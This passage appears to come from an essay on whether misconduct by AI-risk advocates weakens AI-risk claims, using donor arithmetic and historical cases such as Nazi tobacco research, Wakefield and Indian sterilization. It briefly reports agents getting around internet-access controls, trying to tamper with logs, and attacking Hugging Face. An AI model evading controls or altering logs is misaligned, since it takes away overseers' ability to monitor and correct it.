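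The belief that nothing will go wrong can also depend on many steps. If the chance of permanently losing control of AI were only 1 percent a year, the chance of it happening within twenty years would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Advocates can shorten a chain of reasoning by replacing a step with an observation. When Bostrom argued in 2014 that capable machines would resist restraint, he had to rely on abstract reasoning about goals. Since July 2026 people have had records of agents getting around controls on their internet access and trying to tamper with logs. The later steps, especially the one from such incidents to a permanent loss of control, still rest on abstract reasoning.

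Brennan's two special warning signs apply much less to the AI risk claim than to what people build on it. That AI might cause a catastrophe is a conclusion about the world, and it permits nobody to hurt anyone. The second sign does apply to some versions of the priority claim. Carmichael cites a calculation by Bostrom that begins with 10¹⁶ possible future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

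10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives for a change in probability too small to measure. With numbers like these, almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile. A reader can reject the whole calculation and still worry about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in her own lifetime.

The AI risk claim also warrants some extra suspicion if people want it to be true. Someone who knew the Zizians told Brennan that such high stakes offer "a story in which they matter". A lonely person who longs to be a hero may overrate the evidence for extinction, for much the same reason that an angry person finds the case for revenge convincing. She could ask whether she would believe the same evidence about a danger she could do nothing to prevent.

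## Whether misconduct weakens the case for putting money and work into AI risk

The priority claim needs more than a high probability of catastrophe, because a donor shouldn't spend money on a danger they can do nothing about. Effective altruists look for causes that are large, tractable and neglected, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color explains, and the AI risk claim is only about size. The priority claim also requires that the available people and organisations can lower the risk, and that an extra dollar or year of work does more good there than elsewhere.

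Comparing causes in this way can seem heartless. The New Republic gives the example of a programme that costs $10,000 a week and helps former prisoners find work, when the same money spent on malaria nets might save as many as eight lives. The writer dislikes such rankings, but anyone with a limited budget makes them, even without calculating. Work on AI risk has to be compared with other causes in the same way, and its benefits are harder to measure because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented.

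Misconduct by advocates can weaken the case for prioritizing AI risk without affecting the claim that the risk is real, because it may show that the people who would spend the money have poor judgment.

### A grant that might backfire

Imagine a donor who is considering a grant to an AI safety group. She thinks it has a 60 percent chance of reducing the risk and a 20 percent chance of increasing it by the same amount, perhaps because companies would use the research to build more powerful systems sooner. Otherwise it will have no effect. Measured in units of one success, the expected benefit is

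0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

Then she learns that the group's leaders ignored repeated warnings about a dishonest partner. She becomes less confident in their judgment and changes the two chances to 50 and 35 percent:

0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15

The grant has lost more than 60 percent of its value, although she is exactly as worried about AI as before.

Whether she should now give to something else depends on how much better the grant had looked than her best alternative. If it had looked twice as good, it is now only three quarters as good, and she should switch. If it had looked ten times as good, it is still almost four times as good. Many effective altruists think AI safety work is far better than the alternatives, which would explain why scandals rarely change their priorities. But their estimates come partly from the community whose judgment is in question.

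The example also assumes that a failure does only as much harm as a success does good. If a failure does twice as much harm, the expected benefit is 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2 before the news and 0.5 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.2 after it. After the news, then, the grant would be expected to do more harm than good, and the more the donor feared AI, the more reason she would have to refuse it.

A scandal can also make an extra dollar more useful by driving other donors away. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money a field already has, then after a third of the funding disappears, an extra dollar does 1.5 times as much good. The donor's grant would then be worth about 56 percent of its original value instead of 37.5 percent.

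### The companies that worried people built

People worried about AI helped found and fund companies that are now racing to build it. This is the most serious evidence of backfire, and it involves no crime. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the danger, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they would put safety first. Effective altruist donors helped pay for its start, as ABC Color reports. Karnofsky had been Dario Amodei's roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

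*What just happened?*, an essay by a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that AI safety researchers sped AI up. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for much larger language models, partly by arguing that safety researchers needed models that could discuss human values. Paul Christiano and others worked on training models with human ratings of their answers, which also made the models more useful. Some safety researchers joined WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to the essay's author as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

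Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, without the ratings. In response, the essay cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred a model trained with ratings to one more than a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. This finding suggests that the technique mattered, but it doesn't show how long another company would have taken to find it.

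Defenders often say that someone else would have built large language models anyway. Google had invented the design they are based on, and the first GPT model was mainly the work of two researchers, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. But Google did not treat large language models as urgent until ChatGPT appeared. The journalist Karen Hao concluded in her book on OpenAI that, until then, no other company or investor was willing to spend on OpenAI's scale. According to the essay, the rivals people had in mind were often other researchers worried about safety, who were using the same excuse.

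Christiano also argued that holding AI back could be dangerous. If companies neglect an easy improvement for years, they may later adopt it all at once, and society will have less time to adjust. He preferred steady progress that began sooner. The essay objects that people used this argument to speed up whatever they were working on, and assumed that something else would keep the overall pace down. Eventually the supply of computer hardware was almost the only limit left, and investors were paying to expand it. AI investment accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

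The essay's author is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, yet concludes that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power". This is a little awkward, because if faster progress turns out to have been harmless, these people may not have achieved the opposite of what they wanted. But many of them specifically wanted safety research to advance faster than AI's abilities, and the essay makes a strong case that they failed at this, even if they were all sincere.

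### Whether careful developers help

The usual reply is that dangerous technology is safer in careful hands. The imaginary executive who builds what she fears thinks the risk is five percentage points lower if her company gets to superintelligence before a careless rival. If founding the company gives it an even chance of being first, the expected reduction in risk is

0.5 × 5 = 2.5 percentage points

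But suppose the extra competition also brings superintelligence forward by two years. If each lost year of preparation adds one point to the risk, the lost time adds two points, and founding the company still reduces the risk slightly overall. At two points per year, the lost time adds four, and founding the company increases the risk. Two people can therefore agree that Anthropic is the more careful company and still disagree about whether it should exist, because they disagree about how much an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk.

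Some of Anthropic's actions suggest care. It held back an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 to avoid speeding up the AI race, although OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards on a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new agent that July. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

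A year later Amodei was calling for a slowdown. He and Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no country or company could manage the risks alone, as ABC Color reports, while the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft were trying to give AI a more positive image. If everyone running an AI company had been like the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft, governments would probably have heard fewer warnings from inside the industry.

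Anthropic has kept releasing more capable models and is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, which Musk helped create to protect against dangerous AI, ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The evidence that people worried about AI risk sped up AI development is stronger than the evidence that they made AI much safer. Outsiders can see that a company has added safeguards, but not how much those safeguards have reduced the chance of losing control of AI, which nobody knows.

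This record is a good reason to hesitate before founding or funding another AI company in the name of safety. It is a weaker reason to stop paying for work that doesn't involve building more powerful systems, such as checking companies' security or drafting laws. If the founders did bring the danger closer, the problem is now more urgent, even though they look less suited to solving it.

### What the FTX collapse cost the movement

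Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so they didn't think worse of it after FTX. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Only 1 to 2 percent showed in a follow-up question that they knew what effective altruism was. Of those, 65 to 70 percent had a positive opinion of it and 20 to 28 percent a negative one.

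People who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism about 4.4 on average, against 5.6 from those who had not. FTX may not explain the whole gap, since people who follow the news closely enough to know about both have probably come across other criticisms. The numbers are also small, because 1 to 2 percent of 5,600 is only 56 to 112 people. In *Pulse 2024*, the previous round of the survey, 38 percent of those most clearly aware of the movement had a negative opinion of it, but Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the rounds. Both rounds came before the White House started attacking effective altruism by name.

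Members reacted much more strongly. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 collection of findings, includes a survey of the movement taken a month after the collapse. More than 30 percent of respondents had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction with the community both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score afterwards and 4 percent gave a higher one.

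A smaller survey a year later found that 31 percent had stopped using the movement's name but still promoted its projects or ideas. Fewer than 3 percent had stopped donating. People who had left altogether were unlikely to answer, so both surveys probably understate the damage.

Recruitment fell sharply. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, was receiving about 70 percent fewer new pledges in 2023 than in 2022. The movement's main newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. Disgust with Bankman-Fried could explain part of this, but so could the loss of FTX money that had paid for outreach.

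The largest effect on funding, by far, was that FTX's foundation stopped giving. The June 2023 collection's evidence on funding is what fundraisers had heard from major donors, which is weak but the most direct available. A couple of donors had become more cautious about paying to expand the movement, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had changed little. Fundraising for particular causes seemed almost unaffected. These donors apparently distinguished between a cause and the movement that had recommended it, as the grant arithmetic suggests they should.

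The movement has since recovered much of its size. In its progress report, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) says that "downward spirals" after FTX had threatened the movement's existence. In 2025, after two years of decline, the number of people using the Centre's programmes grew by 20 to 25 percent and, by the Centre's own count, attendance at its main conferences rose by 28 percent. The London conference, with 1,596 people, was its largest yet (*A reflection on EA Global London*, 2025). AFP reported in November 2026 that the movement had grown steadily until 2022, suffered badly from FTX and was growing again.

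Robinson's job is to make the movement grow, but his organisation also admits to lasting damage. It planned to have seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had only three, partly because the movement's reputation made some candidates nervous. Money may be less of a problem, since Torres expects billions from Anthropic's stock-market listing, which would be far more than FTX ever gave. None of this shows that the movement's judgment has improved, and a larger, richer movement with the same weaknesses could do more harm.

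### Leaving, going elsewhere or staying

Someone who has lost trust in effective altruists can give up on AI risk, support other people who work on it, or stay in the movement and try to make it more accountable.

It makes sense for a donor to give up on AI risk if no available organisation can reduce it enough to beat the best alternative use of the money. The doctor who prefers malaria nets reached that conclusion without any scandal. A scandal could lead another donor to the same conclusion if AI risk was only a slightly better use of her money than malaria nets, or if the disgraced movement was the only one working on AI risk. But if she leaves because she now thinks the danger is imaginary, she needs evidence about AI to support that belief.

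Going elsewhere makes sense if she trusts the cause more than the people. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, argues for this by imagining that America had barely regulated drones and had paid new graduates and eccentric bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people, instead of listening to aviation engineers about collisions with passenger jets. The joke assumes that an AI catastrophe is about as likely as the dogs, which many of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey would dispute. Greenwood's preference for experienced safety engineers is sensible even if that assumption is wrong. AI agents that break into a company's servers are a problem for ordinary computer security, and many people who are good at computer security have no interest in effective altruism.

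Ordinary experts are less prepared for dangers that have not happened yet. Aviation engineers learn from crashes, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom AFP met at the movement's New York conference, thinks nobody would take AI risk very seriously today "without those pioneers". He may be right, but the first people to notice a danger are not always the best at managing it. The Financial Advisor column *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* (2024) claimed that the movement had died just as the real work of making AI safer began. The movement survived, but the column was right that the work could go on without it.

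Distrust of the movement can even make work on AI risk by other people more valuable. Suppose a safety tester from the movement misses 20 percent of dangerous flaws. A second tester who misses 20 percent, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first tester's, would leave

0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent

of flaws undetected, so hiring her catches another 16 in every hundred. If a scandal persuades a donor that the first tester really misses 40 percent, the two together would leave

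0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent

undetected. The second tester now catches another 32 in every hundred, so the donor's distrust of the first has doubled the value of hiring the second.

This works only if the second tester is independent. Wang (2026) found in the Stanford Review investigation *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that many AI safety groups share funders, so a donor who moves her money from one of them to another may not get an independent tester. She should look for people with different funders, training and friends, who may be expensive to find. Governments have an advantage because they can pay for the work out of taxes and require companies to cooperate.

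Staying makes sense if the people have skills that are hard to find elsewhere and outsiders can see them correcting their faults. If they followed a bad decision rule, for example, they could adopt a better one. *What just happened?* expresses some hope of this, and holds safety researchers to account on the grounds that they think more seriously about their effect on the world than any comparable group. It asks readers to consider who is willing to discuss past mistakes honestly and in public before deciding whom to fund or work for. The researcher who wrote it once downvoted a post critical of OpenAI, apparently for fear that the safety community would alienate the company, and now finds the memory horrifying.

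The Centre for Effective Altruism's strategy for 2025 and 2026 focuses on growth, reputation and finding more donors. More donors would help, because a movement that depends on one rich person has a strong reason not to investigate him. But growth and a better reputation don't replace oversight, and the movement was already growing and well regarded in early 2022. A donor who stays could make her next grant conditional on outside checks of large donors, a board that can dismiss the leaders, and a written statement of what evidence would show that the project was speeding up dangerous AI. She would also have to be willing to stop funding the project if that evidence appeared.

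## Historical causes whose advocates behaved badly

Supporters of other causes have also had to decide what to believe after people on their own side behaved badly. Five cases show how such decisions look in hindsight: the Nazi doctors who campaigned against smoking, the climate scientists whose emails appeared online in 2009, Andrew Wakefield's study of vaccines and autism, the famine forecasts that preceded forced sterilization in India, and John Brown's killings in the fight against slavery. The misconduct ranged from withholding data to mass murder, and it corrupted the evidence in only some of the cases. The cases therefore allow a rough test of the hypothesis that a claim's fate depends more on independent evidence than on how badly its advocates behaved.

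### Tobacco research at Jena

Karl Astel was president of the University of Jena and head of its Institute for Tobacco Hazards Research, which opened in April 1941. The historian Robert Proctor recounts in *The Nazi War on Cancer* (1999) that the institute produced the best evidence yet published that smoking causes lung cancer. Astel was also an SS officer who toured hospitals urging doctors to kill their psychiatric patients, and he later helped organise deportations to the death camps.

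For that study, published in 1943, Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger sent questionnaires to the relatives of 195 people who had died of lung cancer. They sent others to the families of 555 people who had died of other cancers, and to 700 men in Jena who were about as old as the lung cancer victims had been when they died. Of the 109 victims with usable replies, only 3 had been nonsmokers, compared with 16 percent of the 270 Jena men who answered properly. The usual measure of such a gap is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of being a smoker in the two groups:

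victims: 106 / 3 = 35

Jena men: 84 / 16 = 5.25

odds ratio: 35 / 5.25 = 6.7

A critic in 1943 would have had good reasons to distrust the tobacco paper. Astel called opposition to tobacco a "national socialist duty" and hired only nonsmokers, supposedly to keep the institute's work impartial. Schairer's son has said his father stopped an experiment on whether saccharine causes cancer because he feared that a reassuring result would tempt the government to cut sugar rations. If Schairer would abandon one study because of how officials might use it, he could also slant another. But the paper contains a partial check on bias. People who had died of stomach cancer had smoked no more than the general population. If relatives had exaggerated the smoking of anyone who died of cancer, the figure for stomach cancer should have been high too.

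Other researchers then found much the same thing without relying on the Nazi study. Richard Doll told Proctor in 1997 that he had never seen the Nazi study. Doll and Austin Bradford Hill recruited 40,701 British doctors in the early 1950s and, as *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports, the study followed them for 50 years. The American Surgeon General's report of 1964 drew on 25 studies of the Jena type. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* puts their combined odds ratio at 5.43, close to the figure from Jena. The report cited the German work, so the 25 may include it, but most came from elsewhere. The Surgeon General's committee also rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among smokers. It rejected them for a design flaw, because they compared tobacco workers with a general population that includes people too ill to work.

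German researchers suggested a link between smoking and cancer in the 1920s, before the Nazis took power. One of the most prominent, Fritz Lickint, was a social democrat whom the Nazis denied promotion, according to Bachinger, McKee and Gilmore's *Tobacco policies in Nazi Germany*. The paper also found that the regime opposed tobacco only half-heartedly. Propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels blocked a national anti-smoking campaign in 1941, and the army gave soldiers free cigarettes.

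In Germany, the association with Nazism probably harmed the anti-smoking cause. Astel killed himself in 1945, and other leading opponents of tobacco died or lost their jobs. Proctor suspects that memories of the Nazi campaign held back German efforts against smoking, but says this still needs investigation. West Germans smoked more than three times as many cigarettes per person in 1963 as in 1950, though they had also become much richer. Tobacco companies have also used the association. In 1995 Philip Morris ran an advertisement showing a map of Amsterdam with a small "smoking section" fenced off near the old Jewish quarter.

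### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009, someone posted online more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which compiled one of the main records of global temperature. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data to support the claim that people are warming the planet. In the most notorious email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was preparing a graph based partly on tree rings, which stopped tracking temperature reliably after about 1960, and had filled in the later years with thermometer readings. He had also asked a colleague to delete emails that a critic might request under freedom of information law.

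A review led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, was the third inquiry to clear the scientists of dishonesty. It found that their "rigor and honesty as scientists are not in doubt", according to Inside Climate News' *Hacked Email Scientists Exonerated of Misconduct for a Third Time* (2010). But it called the graph misleading, and Financial Advisor's *Criticized climate scientists found to be honest, not open* quotes its complaint of a "consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". The misconduct was therefore closely related to the evidence, because other people can't check data that scientists won't share.

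The university had commissioned the review, so a suspicious reader might discount its opinion of the scientists' honesty but would have less reason to discount its temperature analysis. Russell's team downloaded thermometer records from public sources, wrote its own program in less than two days, and found the same warming the scientists had.

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted earlier temperature studies and set up Berkeley Earth to redo the analysis. Common Dreams (2012) reported that he received $150,000 from a charitable foundation of Charles Koch, an oil billionaire and a leading funder of opposition to climate policy. In 2011 Muller's team concluded that the earlier estimates of warming had been right. Muller (2012) went further in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, writing that humans were "almost entirely the cause". This result counts for more than the university's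 review because it was unwelcome to the person who produced it and presumably to one of his funders. Even so, Anthony Watts, a prominent sceptical blogger, rejected the findings after promising to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found.

Surveys differ on how much trust the scientists lost. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) found that Americans' belief in climate change and trust in scientists fell significantly between 2008 and 2010. An earlier working paper of the same title traced the loss of trust mainly to conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. But *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that in 2006, 72 percent of Americans had at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment, and in 2020, 74 percent did. Both findings can be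 right, since two surveys fourteen years apart could easily miss a dip and a recovery. In June 2010, only about a third of Americans remembered hearing about the emails, and 71 percent of those couldn't recall any details.

### Andrew Wakefield's twelve children

Wakefield, a British doctor, published a paper in *The Lancet* in 1998 that linked the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) to autism. It described twelve children, and the parents of eight said the symptoms began after the vaccination. The misconduct was in the evidence itself. *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* reports that Wakefield hand-picked the children and concealed payments from a lawyer who was suing vaccine manufacturers. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* adds that data were fabricated. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, Wakefield also knew that his own laboratory had refuted his main hypothesis, that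 measles virus caused bowel disease and autism.

Even an honest study of this kind would have been weak evidence. Doctors give the first MMR injection early in a child's second year, about when many parents start to notice signs of autism. Suppose, in round numbers, that 540,000 British children received it each year, that 1 in 200 of them was autistic, and that their parents first noticed at a random moment in a two-year period around the injection. The number of families who would notice within a month after it, by coincidence alone, is

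540,000 × (1 / 200) × (1 / 24) = about 110 a year

Anyone who went looking for eight such families could find them.

Andrew Wakefield's claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism failed before most people knew about his fraud. Other researchers published studies against it within a year, and the journalist Brian Deer did not begin exposing Wakefield until 2004. In 2019, a Danish study of 657,461 children found no link. Exposing the fraud removed a reason to believe the claim, but the large studies gave parents a reason to think it was false. Those studies would have refuted the claim even if Wakefield had been honest and his sample had misled him by chance.

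Many parents were not persuaded, and vaccination fell sharply in Britain. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* connects a steep rise in measles in 2013 to adolescents who had missed their vaccinations during the scare. *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR* reports that about one in three Americans believes childhood vaccines can cause autism. But it cautions that most evidence that Wakefield caused Americans' doubts is anecdotal, because hardly anyone polled the public about MMR before his paper appeared.

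### Famine forecasts and sterilization in India

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone began. He also discussed an Indian proposal to sterilize every man with three or more children. He thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He conceded that this was perhaps coercion, "but coercion in a good cause."

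Seven years later Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilization one of his main projects. States competed to exceed their targets. Officials withheld pay from teachers until the teachers brought in enough people to be sterilized, and refused licences and loans to men without a sterilization certificate. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, and took its men away to be sterilized. Doctors performed about 8 million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, roughly three times as many as the year before. A later government inquiry, the Shah Commission, recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations.

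Ehrlich did not run this programme or commit any crime. The misconduct was the government's, and it did not affect the published population and food figures behind his forecast. Someone who heard about Uttawar in 1976 would have learned almost nothing about whether there would be enough wheat. The forecast proved wrong because harvests grew. New varieties of wheat helped raise India's crop from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere probably killed a few million people in the 1970s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions he had forecast.

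Most people eventually stopped expecting famine on that scale. Ehrlich kept his general view, and in 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was too optimistic about the future.

### John Brown and abolition

One night in May 1856, John Brown, four of his sons and a few other men dragged five pro-slavery settlers from their cabins near Pottawatomie Creek in Kansas and killed them, mostly with swords. In October 1859 he led 21 men in seizing the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to start a slave revolt. The first person they killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway worker. Marines captured Brown within two days, and Virginia hanged him that December.

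Brown's cause was a moral claim, that slavery was wrong and had to end. People could not test that claim by measurement, but they could check its factual premises, such as how slaveholders treated the people they owned. In *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), the abolitionist Theodore Weld drew much of his evidence from Southern newspapers, where slaveholders advertised for runaways and described their scars, brands and missing fingers so that strangers would recognise them. A reader who thought all abolitionists were fanatics could still believe a slaveholder's own description of a man he wanted back. She could also judge for herself the argument that these facts made slavery wrong.

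Accepting the conclusion also did not commit anyone to Brown's methods. William Lloyd Garrison, the best-known white abolitionist, had opposed all violence for decades. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and admired Brown, refused to join the raid because he thought Brown would be trapped. Abraham Lincoln said that agreeing with Brown about slavery could not excuse violence, bloodshed and treason.

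The raid changed many people's opinion of abolitionists, in opposite directions. Some Northerners called Brown a martyr, and Union soldiers were singing about him by 1861. Mississippi complained in its declaration of reasons for leaving the Union that the North had honoured him. White Southerners were right to conclude that some abolitionists would kill them, but a slaveholder's fear of being murdered was no evidence that he was entitled to own people. The United States abolished slavery six years after Brown's death.

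Some people would not call all of this misconduct. The biographer David Reynolds, for example, has been fairly sympathetic to Brown, and slavery ended only after a war that killed far more people than Brown did. But Brown's situation differed from that of a person who fears AI and might take him as a model. He was attacking a wrong already being done to about four million people who had no vote and hardly any legal protection, whereas someone who throws a firebomb at an AI executive's house is acting on a forecast and can still campaign, sue and vote. Harpers Ferry is also weak evidence that such violence works, since the raid freed hardly anyone directly and most of the raiders died as a result.

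### Gravity, evidence and survival

The table sets the misconduct in each case beside the independent evidence.

| Claim | Misconduct | Did it corrupt the evidence? | Independent evidence | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | Complicity in mass murder | No sign that it did | Dozens of studies agreed | Accepted |
| People are warming the planet | Withholding data, a misleading graph | Slightly | Other temperature records agreed | Accepted |
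| MMR causes autism | Fabricated data, hidden payments | Yes | Large studies found no link | Rejected |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Forced sterilization | No | Harvests grew faster than expected | Rejected |
| Slavery is wrong | Murder | No | Slaveholders' own records supported the factual premises | Accepted |

If the gravity of the misconduct decided which claims survived, the link between smoking and cancer should have done worst, and Wakefield's claim should have outlived Brown's. Independent evidence explains the outcomes much better, because it agrees with the verdict in every row. But we should expect the last two columns to agree on the four factual claims, because scientists accept a claim when independent evidence supports it.

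A less circular test is to remove everything the disgraced people contributed and see what remains. The case against smoking would lose one study out of dozens without Astel's institute. Climate scientists would still have had the records kept by two American government agencies without the East Anglian unit, and abolitionists would still have had all their arguments without Brown. But there was almost nothing to connect MMR with autism apart from Wakefield's paper.

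Ehrlich's forecast passes this test but was still wrong. A reader who distrusted him in 1968 could have turned to *Famine 1975!*, which William and Paul Paddock had published the year before. The Paddocks agreed with Ehrlich because they too assumed that harvests could not grow fast enough. Muller was a more useful check on the East Anglian unit because he had expected the earlier temperature studies to be unreliable.

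Independent evidence seems to settle what researchers believe much more reliably than what the public believes. Wakefield's claim has no scientific support, but about a third of Americans accept a version of it. In postwar Germany the movement against smoking was weak despite strong evidence that smoking was harmful, partly because of commercial interests. *Inhaling Democracy* describes how West German cigarette companies, which had experience lobbying the Nazi government, lobbied the new one to rebuild the industry.

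### Population control as a precedent

Of the five cases, population control is the most useful to critics of AI risk. Respected scientists predicted an enormous number of deaths within about a decade and said that ordinary politics was too slow to prevent them. The historian Matthew Connelly shows in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) that a fairly small circle of experts and donors spread the idea through foundations, governments and the United Nations. Ehrlich took the title of *The Population Bomb* from a pamphlet by Hugh Moore, a wealthy paper-cup manufacturer. The scale of the danger became a reason to override people's rights. When Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited India during the Emergency, he praised its government for finally dealing with population.

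That last detail should worry AI risk advocates more than the firebomb at Altman's gate does. The movement's leaders condemned the firebomb at once, whereas respectable people approved of the sterilization campaign while it was going on. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government that used the danger to justify watching or controlling everyone. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on technologies that could destroy civilisation describes a world in which everyone wears a constantly recording device, so that the authorities can stop anyone building such a weapon. He presented this as a possibility to consider and was open about its dangers, but Ehrlich's remarks about helicopters were also only words in a book.

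Unlike India's campaign, which fell mostly on poor men who could not refuse, most proposals to slow AI down would restrict a few of the richest companies in the world, which have lawyers and lobbyists. The airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed would be far more violent, but he meant them to enforce a treaty.

The forecasts also differ in how much time can reveal about them. Ehrlich sounded nearly certain. If he gave mass famine in the 1970s a probability of 95 percent and a sceptic gave it 1 percent, the decade that followed favoured the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of

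0.99 / 0.05 = 20

If Hubinger gives extinction within ten years a probability of 10 percent and a sceptic gives it 1 percent, survival will favour the sceptic by only

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

Hubinger's more modest forecast is easier to defend than Ehrlich's. It is also much harder to catch out, which critics can fairly complain about.

Both forecasts depend on assumptions about technology, but Ehrlich's mistake applies only partly to AI. He underestimated how quickly plant breeders and farmers would improve harvests. People who fear AI could be making the same mistake about methods of controlling it. Yet they expect AI itself to improve quickly, and it is more often outsiders who have underestimated that progress.

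How far did the coercion follow from the forecast? A person who expected famine needed several more beliefs before she could support what happened at Uttawar: that voluntary birth control would be too slow, that forced sterilization would work in time, and that governments may do such things to people. The second of these was plainly false if famine was due in the 1970s. Suppose that each of the 8 million operations of 1976–77 prevented 1.5 births over the following ten years. This is probably generous, since many of the men already had all the children they wanted. In a country of about 600 million, the yearly reduction would be

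8 million × 1.5 / 10 = 1.2 million births, or 0.2 percent of the population

The population was growing by more than 2 percent a year, and the wheat crop had grown by more than 60 percent in five years.

Fertility also fell under voluntary methods. Thailand's government worried about population growth too, and the country's best-known campaigner, Mechai Viravaidya, handed out condoms and held condom-inflating contests. Thai fertility fell from almost six children per woman to about two in roughly twenty years. The economist Amartya Sen compared China under its one-child policy with the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read and nobody forced them to have fewer children. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility fell from 2.8 to 2.0 children per woman in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala.

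The best evidence about what caused the coercion is how it ended. In March 1977 Indian voters voted the Gandhis out, and sterilizations fell from about 8 million to less than 1 million the following year. Nobody had revised the population forecasts, but courts, newspapers and voters could restrain the government again. Fear of overpopulation still deserves some of the blame, because it gave officials their reason and won them approval abroad. I think it was more closely connected to the coercion than the trial evidence showed AI risk to be to the FTX fraud, since no one could have justified mass sterilization by the need for malaria nets. But the same fear produced balloon contests in a neighbouring region, so it can't explain the police action at Uttawar without the Emergency.

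### Chosen cases and hindsight

Three of the five claims survived, but we cannot estimate from them how often causes with badly behaved advocates turn out to be right. Even a random sample of five would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 percent, and these are well-known cases picked because they differ from one another. A critic could reduce the survivors to one by replacing tobacco and climate with American eugenics, whose supporters had tens of thousands of people sterilized, and the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose rivals in genetics went to prison.

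The way people remember causes also distorts the sample. When a cause turns out to be right, people tend to treat its supporters' crimes as an embarrassing episode, and when it turns out to be wrong, they treat the crimes as typical of it. If the Confederacy had won the Civil War, its schoolbooks would presumably have presented Brown as the typical abolitionist. People can also forget the embarrassing episode altogether, as they did with smoking. For decades most histories credited British and American scientists with discovering the link to lung cancer, and Proctor thinks this suited both the victors and Germans who wanted to forget. Nobody would have put tobacco on a list like this one before historians recovered the work at Jena.

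Hindsight also makes the right answer look easier than it was. In 1943 a reader of the Jena study had only a few others to compare it with, and would have been sensible to take it seriously and ask for more studies. A parent in early 1998 had to wait months for the first good studies of MMR. Ehrlich's readers could find contrary evidence sooner, if they knew where to look, because India harvested a record wheat crop the year his book came out and its post office issued a stamp to celebrate.
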